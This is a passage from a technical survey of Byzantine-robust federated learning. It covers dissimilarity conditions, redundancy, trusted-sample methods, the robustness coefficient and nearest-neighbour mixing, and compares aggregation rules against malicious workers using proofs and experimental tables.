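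The earlier example, in which half of the honest workers have the gradient x and half have 3x, meets the condition. The variance is x² and the mean is 2x, so B² = 1/4. The two groups' gradients differ by 2 at x = 1 but by only 0.02 at x = 0.01. An attacker's message that would have looked normal early in training therefore stands out as training approaches the solution.

The server can benefit from this only if its aggregation rule adapts to the shrinking spread. Centred clipping with a fixed radius τ does not adapt, so two attackers among ten workers can still shift its result by 0.2τ in a round when all the honest gradients are almost zero. The medians and Krum with bucketing do not need a radius, so the theorem covers them.

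The theorem follows from the earlier bound for worker momentum. There, the squared honest gradient, averaged over all rounds, was at most 60c(f/n)G² plus terms that vanish as training continues. Write S for that average and R for the vanishing terms. With B² times the squared gradient in place of G², the bound becomes

$$S\le 60c\,\frac fn\,B^2 S+R,\qquad\text{so}\qquad S\le\frac{R}{1-60c\,\frac fn\,B^2}.$$

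The second step requires $B^2<1/(60cf/n)$. The average squared gradient then goes to zero at the same rate as with identical data, up to a constant factor. With c = 1 and f/n = 0.2, B² must be below 1/12, so the honest gradients may typically deviate from their mean by at most 29 per cent of its length. At B² = 1/24, the bound on the average squared gradient is twice as large as with B = 0.

Published values of c are much larger than 1. For the geometric median of random pairs with a fifth of the workers Byzantine, c is 25, and B² must be below 1/300.

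The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. The example with gradients x and 3x has B² = 1/4, which violates the condition even for c = 1. But whatever two attackers send, the trimmed mean of the ten messages lies between x and 3x, so each small step moves the model towards 0. The factor 60 comes from the proof, and Allouah and colleagues found a looser condition in 2023.

### Do large models meet the condition?

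Karimireddy and colleagues argue that most realistic models satisfy the condition because they are overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit every training example. A model that fits every example minimises every honest worker's loss at once.

The paper tests this on MNIST with a small convolutional network, widened by multiplying the number of channels in its convolutional layers and the size of its fully connected layer. The server combined the workers' messages with the geometric median. Three of the 20 workers were Byzantine, and each honest worker held images of only one or two digits. Wider networks reached a lower training loss, and B² fell as the width grew. These results support the direction of the claimed effect but not its size, because the paper does not compare the measured values with the limit in the theorem. Handwritten digits are also unusually easy to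 fit.

B² can be large even when one model fits all the data. In the earlier example, each honest worker holds one of ten digits, and its gradient is non-zero only in the coordinate for that digit. If worker k's gradient has length $r_k$, the squared length of the mean gradient is $\sum_k r_k^2/100$ and the variance is $9\sum_k r_k^2/100$, so B² = 9 at every model. All the gradients vanish once the model fits all ten digits, yet with c = 1 the theorem applies only if fewer than one in 540 workers is an attacker. Real gradients overlap more than those in this example, which lowers B².

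In other cases no shared solution exists, however large the model, because workers label the same input differently and a model gives only one output per input. Suppose two hospitals hold the same scan, and one labels it 1 (ill) and the other 0 (healthy). With squared loss, the best output for the pair is 0.5, where the gradient with respect to the output is −0.5 for the first hospital and +0.5 for the second. The same conflict arises in predictive keyboards, since two people often continue the same phrase with different words. A model could fit both users' data only if its input also identified the user.

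The floor also returns when a model does not fit all its data, whether because it is too small, because training stops early or because a penalty restricts its parameters. Suppose half of the honest workers have the loss $(x-1)^2/2$ and the other half have $3(x-1)^2/2$. Both losses are lowest at x = 1. If every worker adds the penalty $0.1x^2$, the best model moves to x = 0.91, where the two groups' gradients are +0.09 and −0.09. G² is then about 0.008 at the solution, so the floor is very small and near agreement between honest workers is still useful.

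Larger networks have not removed the difficulty in tests so far. ResNet-18 has 11 million parameters and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but in the Muon experiments described earlier, large differences between the workers' data still lowered the network's accuracy by 21 points when eight of the 25 workers were attackers. These runs do not contradict the theorem, because B² may have been too large and the theorem concerns long training, not test accuracy. But they show that having many parameters is, by itself, a poor reason to expect safety.

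### How much agreement exact recovery requires

In *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, Gupta and Vaidya (2020) had already proved that, for convex, differentiable losses, an algorithm can find the exact solution despite up to f Byzantine workers if and only if the honest losses have 2f-redundancy. This means that the models that minimise the sum of any n − 2f honest losses are exactly the models that minimise the sum of all of them. With n = 10 and f = 2, the summed losses of any six honest workers must have the same minimisers as the summed losses of all eight. This condition restricts where the solutions lie but does not bound the gradients elsewhere.

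The first part of the proof shows that the losses must share a solution. Suppose an algorithm that always succeeds runs with ten honest workers. At its output, the ten gradients must add up to zero. Then suppose that worker 1 is Byzantine but reports the same loss as before. The server receives the same messages and returns the same output, but the other nine gradients must add up to zero there, so worker 1's gradient must also be zero. The same argument applies to each worker, so the output minimises every loss.

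A shared solution does not by itself remove the floor. Suppose six honest workers have a loss of zero everywhere, perhaps because their data contain no information about the parameter x, and the other two have the loss x²/2. Every honest loss is lowest at x = 0. Two attackers now claim the loss $(x-10)^2/2$. The server would receive the same reports if the two workers with the solution 10 were honest and the two with 0 were lying, so no algorithm can guarantee an error below 5. Two attackers can cancel the evidence of two honest workers, so the remaining six must have enough information to determine the solution, and here they have none. B² is 3 in both cases, well above the limit in Karimireddy and colleagues' theorem.

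Redundancy allows workers' data to differ. Suppose each worker fits a straight line to its own points, and all honest points lie exactly on y = 2u + 1. One worker may hold only points with u near 0 and another only points with u near 100. Two points with different u determine the line, so redundancy holds if every group of six honest workers has at least two different values of u. Noise in y breaks redundancy, because each group of six then fits a slightly different line.

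Researchers disagree about how often real data come close to meeting this condition. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (Gupta, Doan and Vaidya, 2021) describes 2f-redundancy as arising naturally, with high probability, in many applications, including distributed learning. Liu and colleagues (2021), a group that includes Gupta and Vaidya, consider exact recovery extremely difficult, if not impossible, in practical learning because workers' data distributions usually differ.

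Finding the solution by gradient descent takes more than redundancy. Gupta, Doan and Vaidya let the workers train their own copies of the model between messages, and the server discards the f copies farthest from its current model and averages the rest. With exact gradients and a strongly convex honest loss, this reaches the exact solution if

$$\frac{f}{n-f}\le\frac{\mu}{3\ell},$$

where μ is the least curvature and ℓ the smoothness constant. With two attackers among ten workers, ℓ may be at most 4/3 of μ, so the loss must curve almost equally in all directions. With one attacker the limit is 3. If workers use random batches, an error of the order of σ²f/(n − f) remains even though the honest workers share a solution.

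### When workers nearly agree

Liu and colleagues relaxed redundancy to cover noise and moderate differences in workers' data. Their condition, (2f, ε)-redundancy, requires the solution for any n − f workers to lie within ε of the solution for any n − 2f of them. They proved that a deterministic algorithm needs this property to guarantee an error of ε, and that the property is enough to achieve an error of 2ε.

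The running example shows where the limit comes from. The honest solutions are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, with mean 3. Removing the 1 and one of the 2s leaves six solutions with mean 3.5. No other six have a mean further from 3, so ε is 0.5 for these workers. Now suppose both attackers claim the solution 5.5. The server cannot distinguish the case where the honest workers are the original eight, with mean 3, from the case where they are the eight with the highest values, with mean 4. Whatever it returns is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of these cases.

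The server can get within 2ε of the honest workers' solution if every worker sends its whole loss function. For each possible set of n − f workers, the server finds the solution and measures how far it can move when f of them are left out. It returns the solution that moves least. The honest workers' solution moves by at most ε, so the chosen one does too. The chosen set and the honest set share at least n − 2f workers, and the solution for these shared workers lies within ε of both sets' solutions, so those two solutions are at most 2ε apart.

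This method shows what is possible but is not practical, because the server must solve 255 optimisation problems when there are two attackers among ten workers, and 3.3 million when there are five among 25. Liu and colleagues therefore also analysed gradient descent with a rule that sums the n − f shortest gradients. For two attackers among ten workers, the analysis requires ℓ/μ to be below 2, and even when ℓ = μ the error bound is 20ε. In the running example that is 10, larger than the whole range of honest solutions.

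Gupta and Vaidya also considered losses with no redundancy. If the losses are never negative, an algorithm can always find a model at which some n − 2f honest losses add up to no more than the smallest possible total for all the honest workers. In the running example, six of the eight honest losses would add up to at most 6. The guarantee does not cover the other two workers, who may well be the ones with unusual data.

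### Trusted data at the server

When honest workers don't share a solution, the server can create redundancy if it is allowed to assign the data itself. It can give the same examples to 2f + 1 workers, or five when f = 2. At least three of the five return the correct gradient, so a majority vote finds it. However, each worker does five times as much computation, and the owners must share their data.

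Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, leave the training data with the workers and give the server only a small trusted sample. Their method, Bant, computes a trial loss $\hat L$ on this sample and checks how much each worker's gradient would reduce it:

$$\theta_i=\hat L(x)-\hat L(x-\gamma g_i).$$

The server ignores any gradient that would not lower the trial loss. It weights each remaining gradient by its share of the total reduction, averaged with that worker's weights from earlier rounds. Because the server uses its own data to test each gradient, it does not need an honest majority, and the theory requires only one honest worker.

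The floor remains even with a trusted sample. For a convex trial loss, Molodtsov and colleagues proved that the average squared honest gradient is at most 3G² + 4ζ(N), plus terms that vanish with longer training and smaller steps. The error ζ(N) shrinks roughly as 1/N with the sample size N, and G² bounds each honest worker's deviation, not just the average deviation. The term 3G² remains even without attackers, because the sample represents the server's own distribution. In the running example, suppose the server's data have the solution 1. Near x = 1, Bant rejects every gradient that would move the model towards 3, and training settles at 1. Trusted data help to the extent that they resemble the honest workers' combined data.

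*Trial and Trust* also misstates the earlier result on this point. Its condition has a constant part $\delta_1$, which corresponds to G², and a part $\delta_2$ that multiplies the squared gradient, which corresponds to B². Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training reaches the solution when $\delta_1=0$ and $\delta_2$ is small enough, and that a positive $\delta_1$ causes the floor. When Molodtsov and colleagues introduce their condition, they cite this work for the opposite claim, that Byzantine workers make a chosen accuracy unattainable when $\delta_1=0$. The later remark in *Trial and Trust* that the $\delta_1$ term is unavoidable agrees with the original result.

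Molodtsov and colleagues tested the method on heart recordings from five hospitals and used 100 recordings from a separate public dataset as the trusted sample. The table shows how well each method detected atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The score is the square root of sensitivity times specificity, so a perfect score is 1.

| Method | No attack | False labels, 3 of 5 attack | Reversed mean, 4 of 5 attack | A Little Is Enough, 2 of 5 attack |
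|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging (Adam optimiser) | 0.956 | 0.262 | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| Centred clipping with bucketing | 0.947 | 0.829 | 0.035 | 0.870 |
| Centred clipping with nearest-neighbour mixing | 0.954 | 0.840 | 0.027 | 0.876 |
| Bant | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.947 |

The defences can be compared fairly only in the last column, because the clipping methods have no guarantee when half or more of the workers attack. Bant was clearly better there too. Its result with four attackers is less impressive on the F1 score, which fell from 0.830 to 0.676. That score also counts false alarms relative to the number of true cases.

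### A shared representation with personal parts

Honest workers that cannot share a whole model may still be able to share part of it. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) splits the model into a representation, which turns an input into a list of features, and a final linear layer, called the head, which turns the features into a prediction. All workers share the representation, but each keeps its own head.

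In each round, a worker first fits its head to its own data. It then computes the gradient of its loss with respect to the shared representation and sends the momentum of that gradient to the server. The server combines the workers' momentums with a robust rule, so attackers can influence only the representation.

For example, suppose the labels follow $y=h_i(u_1+2u_2)$, where $h_i$ is 1 for half of the honest workers and 3 for the rest. A single linear model cannot fit both groups, because one needs the coefficients 1 and 2 and the other needs 3 and 6. Suppose instead that the workers share only b in the feature $u_1+bu_2$, and each worker fits its own multiplier. The honest workers then share the solution b = 2, where each fits its data perfectly with multiplier $h_i$ and has zero gradient with respect to b.

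Toso and colleagues proved that, under this kind of structure, the guarantee contains no permanent term for differences between the workers' models. Some error does remain because of noisy labels. Apart from logarithmic factors, it is at most of the order of

$$\kappa\sigma^2\left(\frac{p}{\tau(n-f)}+\frac{\max(p,q)}{\tau}\right),$$

where κ is the robustness coefficient, σ² now measures the label noise, p and q are the numbers of parameters in the representation and one head, and τ is the number of examples each worker uses to fit its head in a round. More training does not reduce this error, and the second term does not shrink with more workers. With a million shared parameters and 1,000 examples, that term is 1,000κσ², so the bound says little about large networks.

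The proof also requires a representation that fits every honest worker's data up to noise, a starting point close to it, and a small enough κ. Whether the limit on κ is necessary is an open question. Workers with conflicting labels can meet these conditions because their heads can differ, but workers that need different features cannot.

In the experiments, the server used Krum or the trimmed mean after nearest-neighbour mixing. Two of the experiments tested image classification, with 50 honest and five Byzantine workers in each round. On CIFAR-10, each worker held images from two classes. With Krum under the mimic attack, accuracy on the workers' own test data rose from 46.4 per cent with one common model to 88.5 per cent with personal heads. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, it rose from 70.3 to 92.4 per cent.

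The gain on CIFAR-10 partly reflects an easier task. A personal head only has to distinguish its worker's two classes, so it would score about 50 per cent by guessing, while the common model has to choose among ten. This affects the results on FEMNIST, and on exam scores from 139 schools, less. On the exam scores, with 20 honest and five Byzantine workers in each round, personal heads reduced the squared error by 3.5 per cent under the mimic attack and by up to 17.7 per cent under the A Little Is Enough attack.

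With personal heads, training would give the hospitals a common set of features and one diagnostic model each. A new hospital would need its own labelled data before it could use the features.

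## 2023: nearest-neighbour mixing and rules that reach the floor

When no single model is optimal for every honest worker, some error always remains, and an aggregation rule can at best come close to this floor. Bucketing had already achieved an error of the same order as the floor, f/n times G², but only on average over the server's random shuffles. In 2023 Allouah and colleagues introduced a measure of robustness that applies to every round. They also introduced nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM), which brings many existing rules to the floor's order by that measure.

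### A coefficient for the worst case

The measure is the robustness coefficient κ. Let S be any group of n − f of the received vectors and $\bar g_S$ their average. A rule F has coefficient κ if, for every possible list of vectors and every such group,

$$\|F(g_1,\dots,g_n)-\bar g_S\|^2\le\frac{\kappa}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|g_i-\bar g_S\|^2.$$

The right side is κ times the variance within the group. The honest group is unknown, so the inequality must hold for every group. With ten workers and two attackers, there are 45 groups.

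Karimireddy and colleagues' condition for bucketing limits the expected error, averaged over sampling noise and the server's shuffle, so it allows large errors in individual rounds. In the mimic example, the honest values have mean 0 and variance 1, and the median of random pairs is wrong by 1 in one round out of 21 on average. Its expected squared error is therefore about 0.05 times the variance, but its error in the worst round is as large as it would be without pairing.

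A worst-case guarantee implies one in expectation. Allouah and colleagues showed that a rule with coefficient κ meets the earlier condition with the constant c = κn/(2f), which is 2.5κ for n = 10 and f = 2. The reverse does not hold, because the average error can be small even when a few rounds have large errors.

### Why the coefficient cannot be zero

Suppose n − f workers send 0 and f workers send 1. If the workers that sent 0 are the honest ones, their values have zero variance, so any rule with a finite coefficient must return 0.

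But the honest group could also consist of the f workers that sent 1 and n − 2f of those that sent 0. Its mean is then f/(n − f) and its variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². The rule still returns 0, so the ratio of squared error to variance is

$$\frac{f^2/(n-f)^2}{f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2}=\frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

No rule can have a smaller coefficient. When f ≥ n/2, no coefficient exists, because on the same inputs a rule would have to return both 0 and 1.

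Allouah and colleagues also derived upper bounds on the coefficients of four common rules. The table lists these bounds for n = 10 and f = 2, first without numerical constants, as in the paper's main comparison, and then with the constants from the proofs. It uses the version of Krum that tolerates any f < n/2.

| Aggregation rule | Formula without constants | Value | With proven constants |
|---|---|---|---|
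| Lower bound for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Trimmed mean | f/(n − 2f) × (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 0.44 | 2.67 |
| Krum | 1 + f/(n − 2f) | 1.33 | 8.00 |
| Geometric median | (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 1.78 | 7.11 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 1.78 | 7.11 |

The constants reverse the order of Krum and the medians, so the table doesn't reliably show which of these three is better. How the coefficients change with the share of attackers is more informative. With one attacker among 100 workers, and ignoring the constants, the lower bound and the trimmed mean's coefficient both fall to about 0.01, while the coefficients for Krum and the medians stay just above 1.

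Tighter proofs would not close this gap. When the honest workers are evenly split between +1 and −1, a single attacker can make Krum and both medians output one of those two values. Their squared error then equals the honest variance, so their coefficients are at least 1 however small the attacker's share of the workers.

The trimmed mean avoids this because, if any false values survive the trimming, at least as many honest values have been cut off at each end. Each surviving false value therefore lies between two discarded honest values and is no further from the honest mean than the more distant of the two. The result differs from the honest mean only because of the surviving false values and the discarded honest ones. There are at most f of the former and 2f of the latter, so when f is small, they have little effect on the average of the n − 2f values that remain.

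### From the coefficient to the final error

Allouah and colleagues then proved what a coefficient means for training. Workers send exact gradients, and the server takes T steps of size 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the smoothness constant. It cannot see the honest gradient, so it returns the model $\hat x$ at which the aggregate was shortest. With Δ the excess of the honest loss at the start over its minimum, the theorem states that

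$$\|\nabla L_H(\hat x)\|^2\le 4\kappa G^2+\frac{4\ell\Delta}{T}.$$

The proof follows the honest loss from one step to the next. If $R_t$ is the aggregate in round t, smoothness and the chosen step size give

$$\|\nabla L_H(x_{t-1})\|^2\le\|R_t-\nabla L_H(x_{t-1})\|^2+2\ell\big(L_H(x_{t-1})-L_H(x_t)\big).$$

A long honest gradient must therefore come with either a large aggregation error or a large drop in the loss. The coefficient limits the first to κG² in every round. The drops add up to at most Δ over the whole run, so averaging over the T rounds gives

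$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\nabla L_H(x_{t-1})\|^2\le\kappa G^2+\frac{2\ell\Delta}{T}.$$

The last step of the published proof wrongly equates the honest gradient at the returned model with the aggregate there. The two can differ by up to $\sqrt\kappa\,G$ in norm. With this difference included, the same argument gives a bound of 10κG² + 8ℓΔ/T, which has the same order. The averaged bound does not depend on this step, and it would hold in expectation if the server returned a model picked at random from the run.

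The averaged bound cannot be improved in general. In the example behind the error floor, every rule with a finite coefficient stopped at a squared honest gradient of κG², where κ is the smallest possible coefficient. This value is four times the floor, so reaching the floor means matching its order, G² times a constant multiple of f/n.

Exact gradients take a lot of computation, because each worker must process all its data in every round. For workers that send momentum computed on random batches, Allouah and colleagues proved an expected squared gradient of at most 36κG² plus terms that fall at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$. The expectation is only over the batches and the random choice of which model to return.

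### Nearest-neighbour mixing step by step

The trimmed mean already has a coefficient of the right order. Krum and the medians do not, and nearest-neighbour mixing repairs them. For each received vector, the server finds the n − f vectors closest to it, counting the vector itself, and replaces it with their average:

$$y_i=\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j\in N_i}g_j,$$

where $N_i$ contains the n − f nearest neighbours of $g_i$. The server then applies an ordinary aggregation rule to $y_1,\dots,y_n$.

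In the running example, the server receives 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 100 and 100. The eight values nearest to any honest value are the eight honest ones, which average 3, so mixing replaces each of them with 3. The eight values nearest to 100 are the two 100s, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2, which average 27.6, so mixing replaces each 100 with 27.6. After mixing, Krum, both medians and the trimmed mean return 3, the exact honest mean. Without mixing, the medians could be off by half a unit, and the trimmed mean returned 3.5.

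Attackers that stay within the honest range are harder to neutralise. In the mimic example, the eight values nearest to +1 are all six values of +1 and two of −1, so each +1 becomes 0.5. The eight nearest to −1 are four values of −1 and four of +1, so each −1 becomes 0. Mixing lowers the median from 1 to 0.5 and its squared error from 1 to 0.25. The trimmed mean stays at 0.33, so mixing does not improve every rule on every input.

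Mixing makes the honest vectors much more alike but also moves their mean. Here, the variance of the honest values falls from 1 to 0.06, and their mean shifts from 0 to 0.25.

### Why the spread shrinks in every round

The mixed vector of an honest worker and the honest mean are both averages of n − f vectors. At most f of the worker's nearest neighbours can come from attackers, and each of these replaces one honest vector, so the two averages differ in at most f vectors on each side. An attacker's vector also has to lie close to the worker's own gradient to be among the nearest. Allouah and colleagues used these two facts to prove that, for each honest worker i,

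$$\|y_i-\bar g\|^2\le\frac{4f}{n-f}\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j\in H}\|g_j-g_i\|^2.$$

Averaged over all honest workers, the sum on the right becomes twice the honest variance. With $\bar y$ for the mean of the honest mixed vectors, this gives

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in H}\|y_i-\bar y\|^2+\|\bar y-\bar g\|^2\le\frac{8f}{n-f}\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in H}\|g_i-\bar g\|^2.$$

The first term on the left is the remaining variance and the second is the squared shift of the mean. Their sum is at most 8f/(n − f) times the original variance, or about 8 per cent of it with one attacker among 100 workers. With no attackers, every mixed vector equals the honest mean.

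The inequality holds for any input and involves no random draw, so attackers cannot benefit from an unlucky round. The server still passes n vectors to the rule, at most f of which belong to attackers, whereas bucketing can multiply the attackers' share by the group size.

A rule with coefficient κ then makes a squared error of at most κ times the remaining variance, measured from the shifted mean. Combining this error with the shift gives the coefficient of the rule after mixing:

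$$\kappa'\le\frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1).$$

If κ is bounded by a constant, κ′ is of order f/n. With one attacker, nearest-neighbour mixing lowers the geometric median's proven coefficient from 4.1 to 0.41 for 100 workers, and from 4.0 to 0.04 for 1,000.

The guarantee from this formula weakens as the share of attackers grows. For n = 10 and f = 2 it gives 2(κ + 1), which raises the geometric median's proven coefficient from 7.1 to 16.2. In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out that mixing improves the guarantee only if f/n is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always less than 1/9. This limit applies to the proven bounds, and mixing can still reduce the actual error when f/n is higher. In the mimic example, a fifth of the workers were attackers, and mixing cut the median's squared error to a quarter.

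Nearest-neighbour mixing needs the distance between every pair of vectors, so its computation grows as dn² for n workers and d parameters. For a model with a million parameters, ten workers have 45 pairs and require about 45 million squared differences per round. With 1,000 workers, there are about 500,000 pairs and 500 billion squared differences. Allouah and colleagues note that Krum requires the same order of computation and that approximate neighbour searches could be faster. Erbani and colleagues consider the computation prohibitive for large-scale training. The server must also know f, or an upper limit on it, to decide how many neighbours to average.

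### The 2023 experiments

In the experiment that showed bucketing's weaknesses, Allouah and colleagues also compared NNM with bucketing and the plain rules on MNIST. Four of the 17 workers were attackers, and the workers' data differed greatly. The workers sent momentum from batches of 25 images. The table shows each rule's accuracy with NNM in per cent, and the last column gives its lowest accuracy with bucketing under any of the five attacks. Each entry is again the highest accuracy reached during training.

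| Rule after NNM | A Little Is Enough | Reversed mean | False labels | Sign flipping | Mimic | Lowest with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 78.3 | 70.1 | 93.1 | 82.4 | 97.7 | 36.1 |
| Geometric median | 81.3 | 75.3 | 94.2 | 86.3 | 97.2 | 39.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.5 | 75.2 | 93.4 | 85.1 | 97.4 | 42.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 79.0 | 79.9 | 94.8 | 84.8 | 96.0 | 42.8 |

With NNM, no rule fell below 70 per cent under any attack, while every bucketed rule fell below 43 per cent under at least one. NNM gave the best result under all five attacks for Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. The geometric median was an exception. It reached 92.0 per cent against A Little Is Enough without mixing, and it did better with bucketing than with NNM against sign flipping, false labels and mimic. Its lowest score was still higher with NNM, at 75.3 per cent, than without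 mixing, at 57.9 per cent.

The choice of rule after NNM seems to matter little, since the four rules score similarly and the spread between runs reached nine points. All four still score below training without attackers, which reached 98.0 per cent. The gap was smallest for mimic and largest for the reversed mean and A Little Is Enough, the two attacks tuned to the defence.

NNM helped the trimmed mean more than the theory predicts. Its coefficient already has the right order without NNM, and adding NNM worsens the proven bound, yet its lowest accuracy rose from 27.5 to 79.0 per cent. Allouah and colleagues suggest that analysing average inputs instead of the worst ones might explain this improvement.

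On CIFAR-10, two of 17 workers were Byzantine and training lasted 2,000 steps. Allouah and colleagues tested moderate and small differences between the workers' data, but not the large differences used on MNIST, because CIFAR-10 is harder. Under the A Little Is Enough attack, every rule did clearly better with NNM than with bucketing at both levels of difference. Even when the data were fairly similar, with bucketing the coordinate-wise median stayed at about 10 per cent accuracy and the geometric median barely reached 30. The false-label attack was much weaker, and all methods reached good accuracy. With similar data, the rules with NNM learned almost as fast as training without attackers, while bucketing was slower, especially with Krum.

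### Later methods: a smaller constant or a lower floor

The permanent error of a good rule is a constant times (f/n)G². Under G-dissimilarity alone, later rules can reduce only the constant. Lowering the error further requires a smaller G² or an additional assumption about the workers or the starting model.

Wang and colleagues' truncated-quadratic rule belongs to the first kind. It modifies centred clipping, which shortens distant vectors but lets each of them keep pulling with full strength τ. The new rule ignores vectors outside the radius:

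$$v\leftarrow v+\frac1n\sum_{i:\ \|g_i-v\|\le\tau}(g_i-v).$$

In the running example with two values of 100, suppose both rules use a radius of 3 and start from the median of 3.5. Centred clipping settles at 3.75, where the eight honest values balance the upward pull of 3 from each of the two attackers. The truncated-quadratic rule gives the attackers no weight and settles at 3, the honest mean.

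The radius in the guarantee depends on the honest mean and variance, which the server does not know. Wang and colleagues estimate them with the median and the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median. This works in the example, where the estimated radius is 3. The estimate can fail if attackers copy an honest worker. With six values of +1 and four of −1, the median is 1 and the median absolute deviation is 0, so a rule that starts from the median has a radius of 0 and returns 1.

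With f/n written as δ, Wang and colleagues prove the same coefficient for their rule and for centred clipping:

$$\kappa=\frac{4\delta}{1-2\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}}.$$

This is 4 for two attackers among ten workers and 0.05 for one among 100. The proven values for the geometric median after NNM are larger, at 16.2 and 0.41. The order for small δ is the same, so only the constant improves. The proof requires every honest gradient to lie within G of the honest mean, while NNM's guarantee only limits the average.

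Wang and colleagues compared their truncated-quadratic rule with other rules, with and without NNM, on MNIST with 20 workers and half of the data sorted by digit. Under an attack that sends a large negative multiple of the honest mean, their rule had the highest accuracy for every number of attackers up to nine. Rules with NNM also kept a high accuracy with nine attackers, while most rules without it lost accuracy beyond six. With six attackers and more than 80 per cent of the data sorted by digit, the rules with NNM failed and the truncated-quadratic rule did not.

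That attack suits the new rule because, with six attackers, each sends the honest mean reversed and multiplied by seven, which puts the false vectors far outside the honest range. Wang and colleagues also tested six attacks, but their tabulated results for these leave out NNM. With six attackers and half of the data sorted, the truncated-quadratic rule had the highest worst-case accuracy across the attacks, at 93.4 per cent, compared with 86.8 for the coordinate-wise median. The rule equivalent to centred clipping did better than the truncated-quadratic rule against two attacks whose messages are similar to honest ones, with 95.1 per cent against 93.4 for A Little Is Enough and 96.3 against 95.0 for mimic. However, the clipping rule failed completely against one of the other attacks, with an accuracy of 9.8 per cent.

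Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, instead learn how much weight to give each worker by minimising the weighted loss $\sum_i w_iL_i(x)$ over both the model and the weights. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, none may exceed a cap, and only a limited number may be above zero. In each round, the server takes a trial step with the current weights and sends the trial model to the workers, which return their losses and gradients for it. The server then raises the weights of workers whose gradients help reduce the weighted loss. Each round requires two exchanges of messages.

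Learned weights do not remove the ambiguity behind the floor. In the example with solutions 8, 8 and eight zeros, suppose the server must give equal weight to exactly eight workers. It can bring the weighted loss to zero by dropping the two workers whose solution is 8. If those two are honest, the model ends at the wrong point, as it does with the trimmed mean.

The guarantee assumes that no attacker's gradient is longer than the longest honest one and that the honest workers' losses and gradients differ by limited amounts. A server can approximate the first condition by clipping. Even with no other sources of error, the bound for one attacker among 1,000 workers allows a squared error of about four times the honest variance, compared with 0.04 times for the geometric median after NNM. The guarantee is therefore weaker than NNM's when attackers are rare, regardless of how the method performs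 in practice.

Parsa and colleagues tested the method with 200 workers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 with moderately different data and 40 per cent attackers sending gradients from false labels, it reached 70.5 per cent accuracy, 8.3 points above the next best defence. With very different data and reversed gradients, the lead was 3.1 points. Against the A Little Is Enough attack, it was about level with the strongest alternatives. The comparison included bucketing but not NNM, so the tests do not show how NNM compares. Bucketing was also at a disadvantage, because with 40 per cent attackers about 64 per cent of random pairs include at least one attacker.

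Clipping gradients before aggregation is a simpler addition to a robust rule. The server shortens every gradient longer than a threshold to that length, but a fixed threshold suits only part of training. In the running example, the honest gradients at x = 6 range from 1 to 5, so a threshold of 5 leaves them intact. At the solution, x = 3, no honest gradient is longer than 2, so the same threshold lets an attacker send one more than twice as long as any of them. A threshold of 2 would prevent this but would shorten five of the eight honest gradients at x = 6.

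*The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) found that clipping gradients at a fixed threshold helped against some attacks but was useless or harmful against others. Its adaptive clipping method preserves the guarantees of the robust rule applied after it. The method consistently improved accuracy on image classification, especially when workers' data differed greatly and attacks were strong. It supplements other defences, so it does not compete directly with NNM.

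Adaptive clipping also improves the guarantee for the permanent error if training starts from a good model. This is compatible with the lower bound, which makes no assumption about the starting point. Knowing that the honest gradient is already short at the start rules out some of the situations that make the floor unavoidable. The improvement therefore does not apply when training starts from random parameters.

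Fair gradient clipping, published in 2026, is a variant of centred clipping with a guarantee of the right order. According to Wang and colleagues, distant attackers still bias it, as they do centred clipping.

The weighted loss of Erbani and colleagues is the one method here that reduces G² itself. It addresses workers that hold different mixes of classes. If a share $p_i^c$ of worker i's examples belongs to class c, and $\mu^c$ is the average gradient for that class over all honest data, then with enough examples

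$$\nabla L_i\approx\sum_c p_i^c\,\mu^c.$$

The workers' gradients differ because their class shares differ. Before training, the server announces a target class mix $q$, such as the mix in all the data combined. Each worker then multiplies the loss on its class-$c$ examples by $q^c/p_i^c$, which makes its gradient approximately $\sum_c q^c\mu^c$, the same for every worker.

For example, suppose the average gradient is 10 for sevens and 0 for ones. A worker whose data is 90 per cent sevens has a gradient of 9, and one whose data is 10 per cent sevens has a gradient of 1. If half of all workers are of each type, the variance is 16. If the target share of each digit is one half, the first worker multiplies the loss on its sevens by 0.56 and on its ones by 5, and the second does the reverse. Both workers then have a gradient of 5, so the variance is zero and the floor disappears, whichever robust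 rule the server uses.

The method needs no trusted data, estimate of f, or extra computation. Attackers can lie about their class shares when the server sets the target, but Erbani and colleagues argue that this has limited effect. They report that the weighted loss clearly outperforms earlier defences, including NNM, on heterogeneous data. The server can combine the weighted loss with NNM.

Its main assumption is that examples of the same class look alike at every worker. Two hospitals with different scanners violate this assumption because their images of the same disease differ, so their gradients differ whatever weights they use. A worker with no examples of a class cannot contribute that class's gradient at any weight. If it has only a few, the large weight multiplies their sampling noise. In the example, each of the first worker's ones counts nine times as much as each of its sevens.

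## Better measures of difference, and a lower tolerance for attackers, 2023 to 2026

The guarantees for nearest-neighbour mixing and the rules that followed it require a finite G², which some ordinary learning problems do not have. In a second 2023 paper, Allouah and colleagues derived limits under the weaker (G,B)-dissimilarity condition. These limits cover many more problems but are stricter. If honest gradients differ in scale as well as in position, training can fail even when far fewer than half of the workers are attackers.

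### Least squares breaks the usual measure

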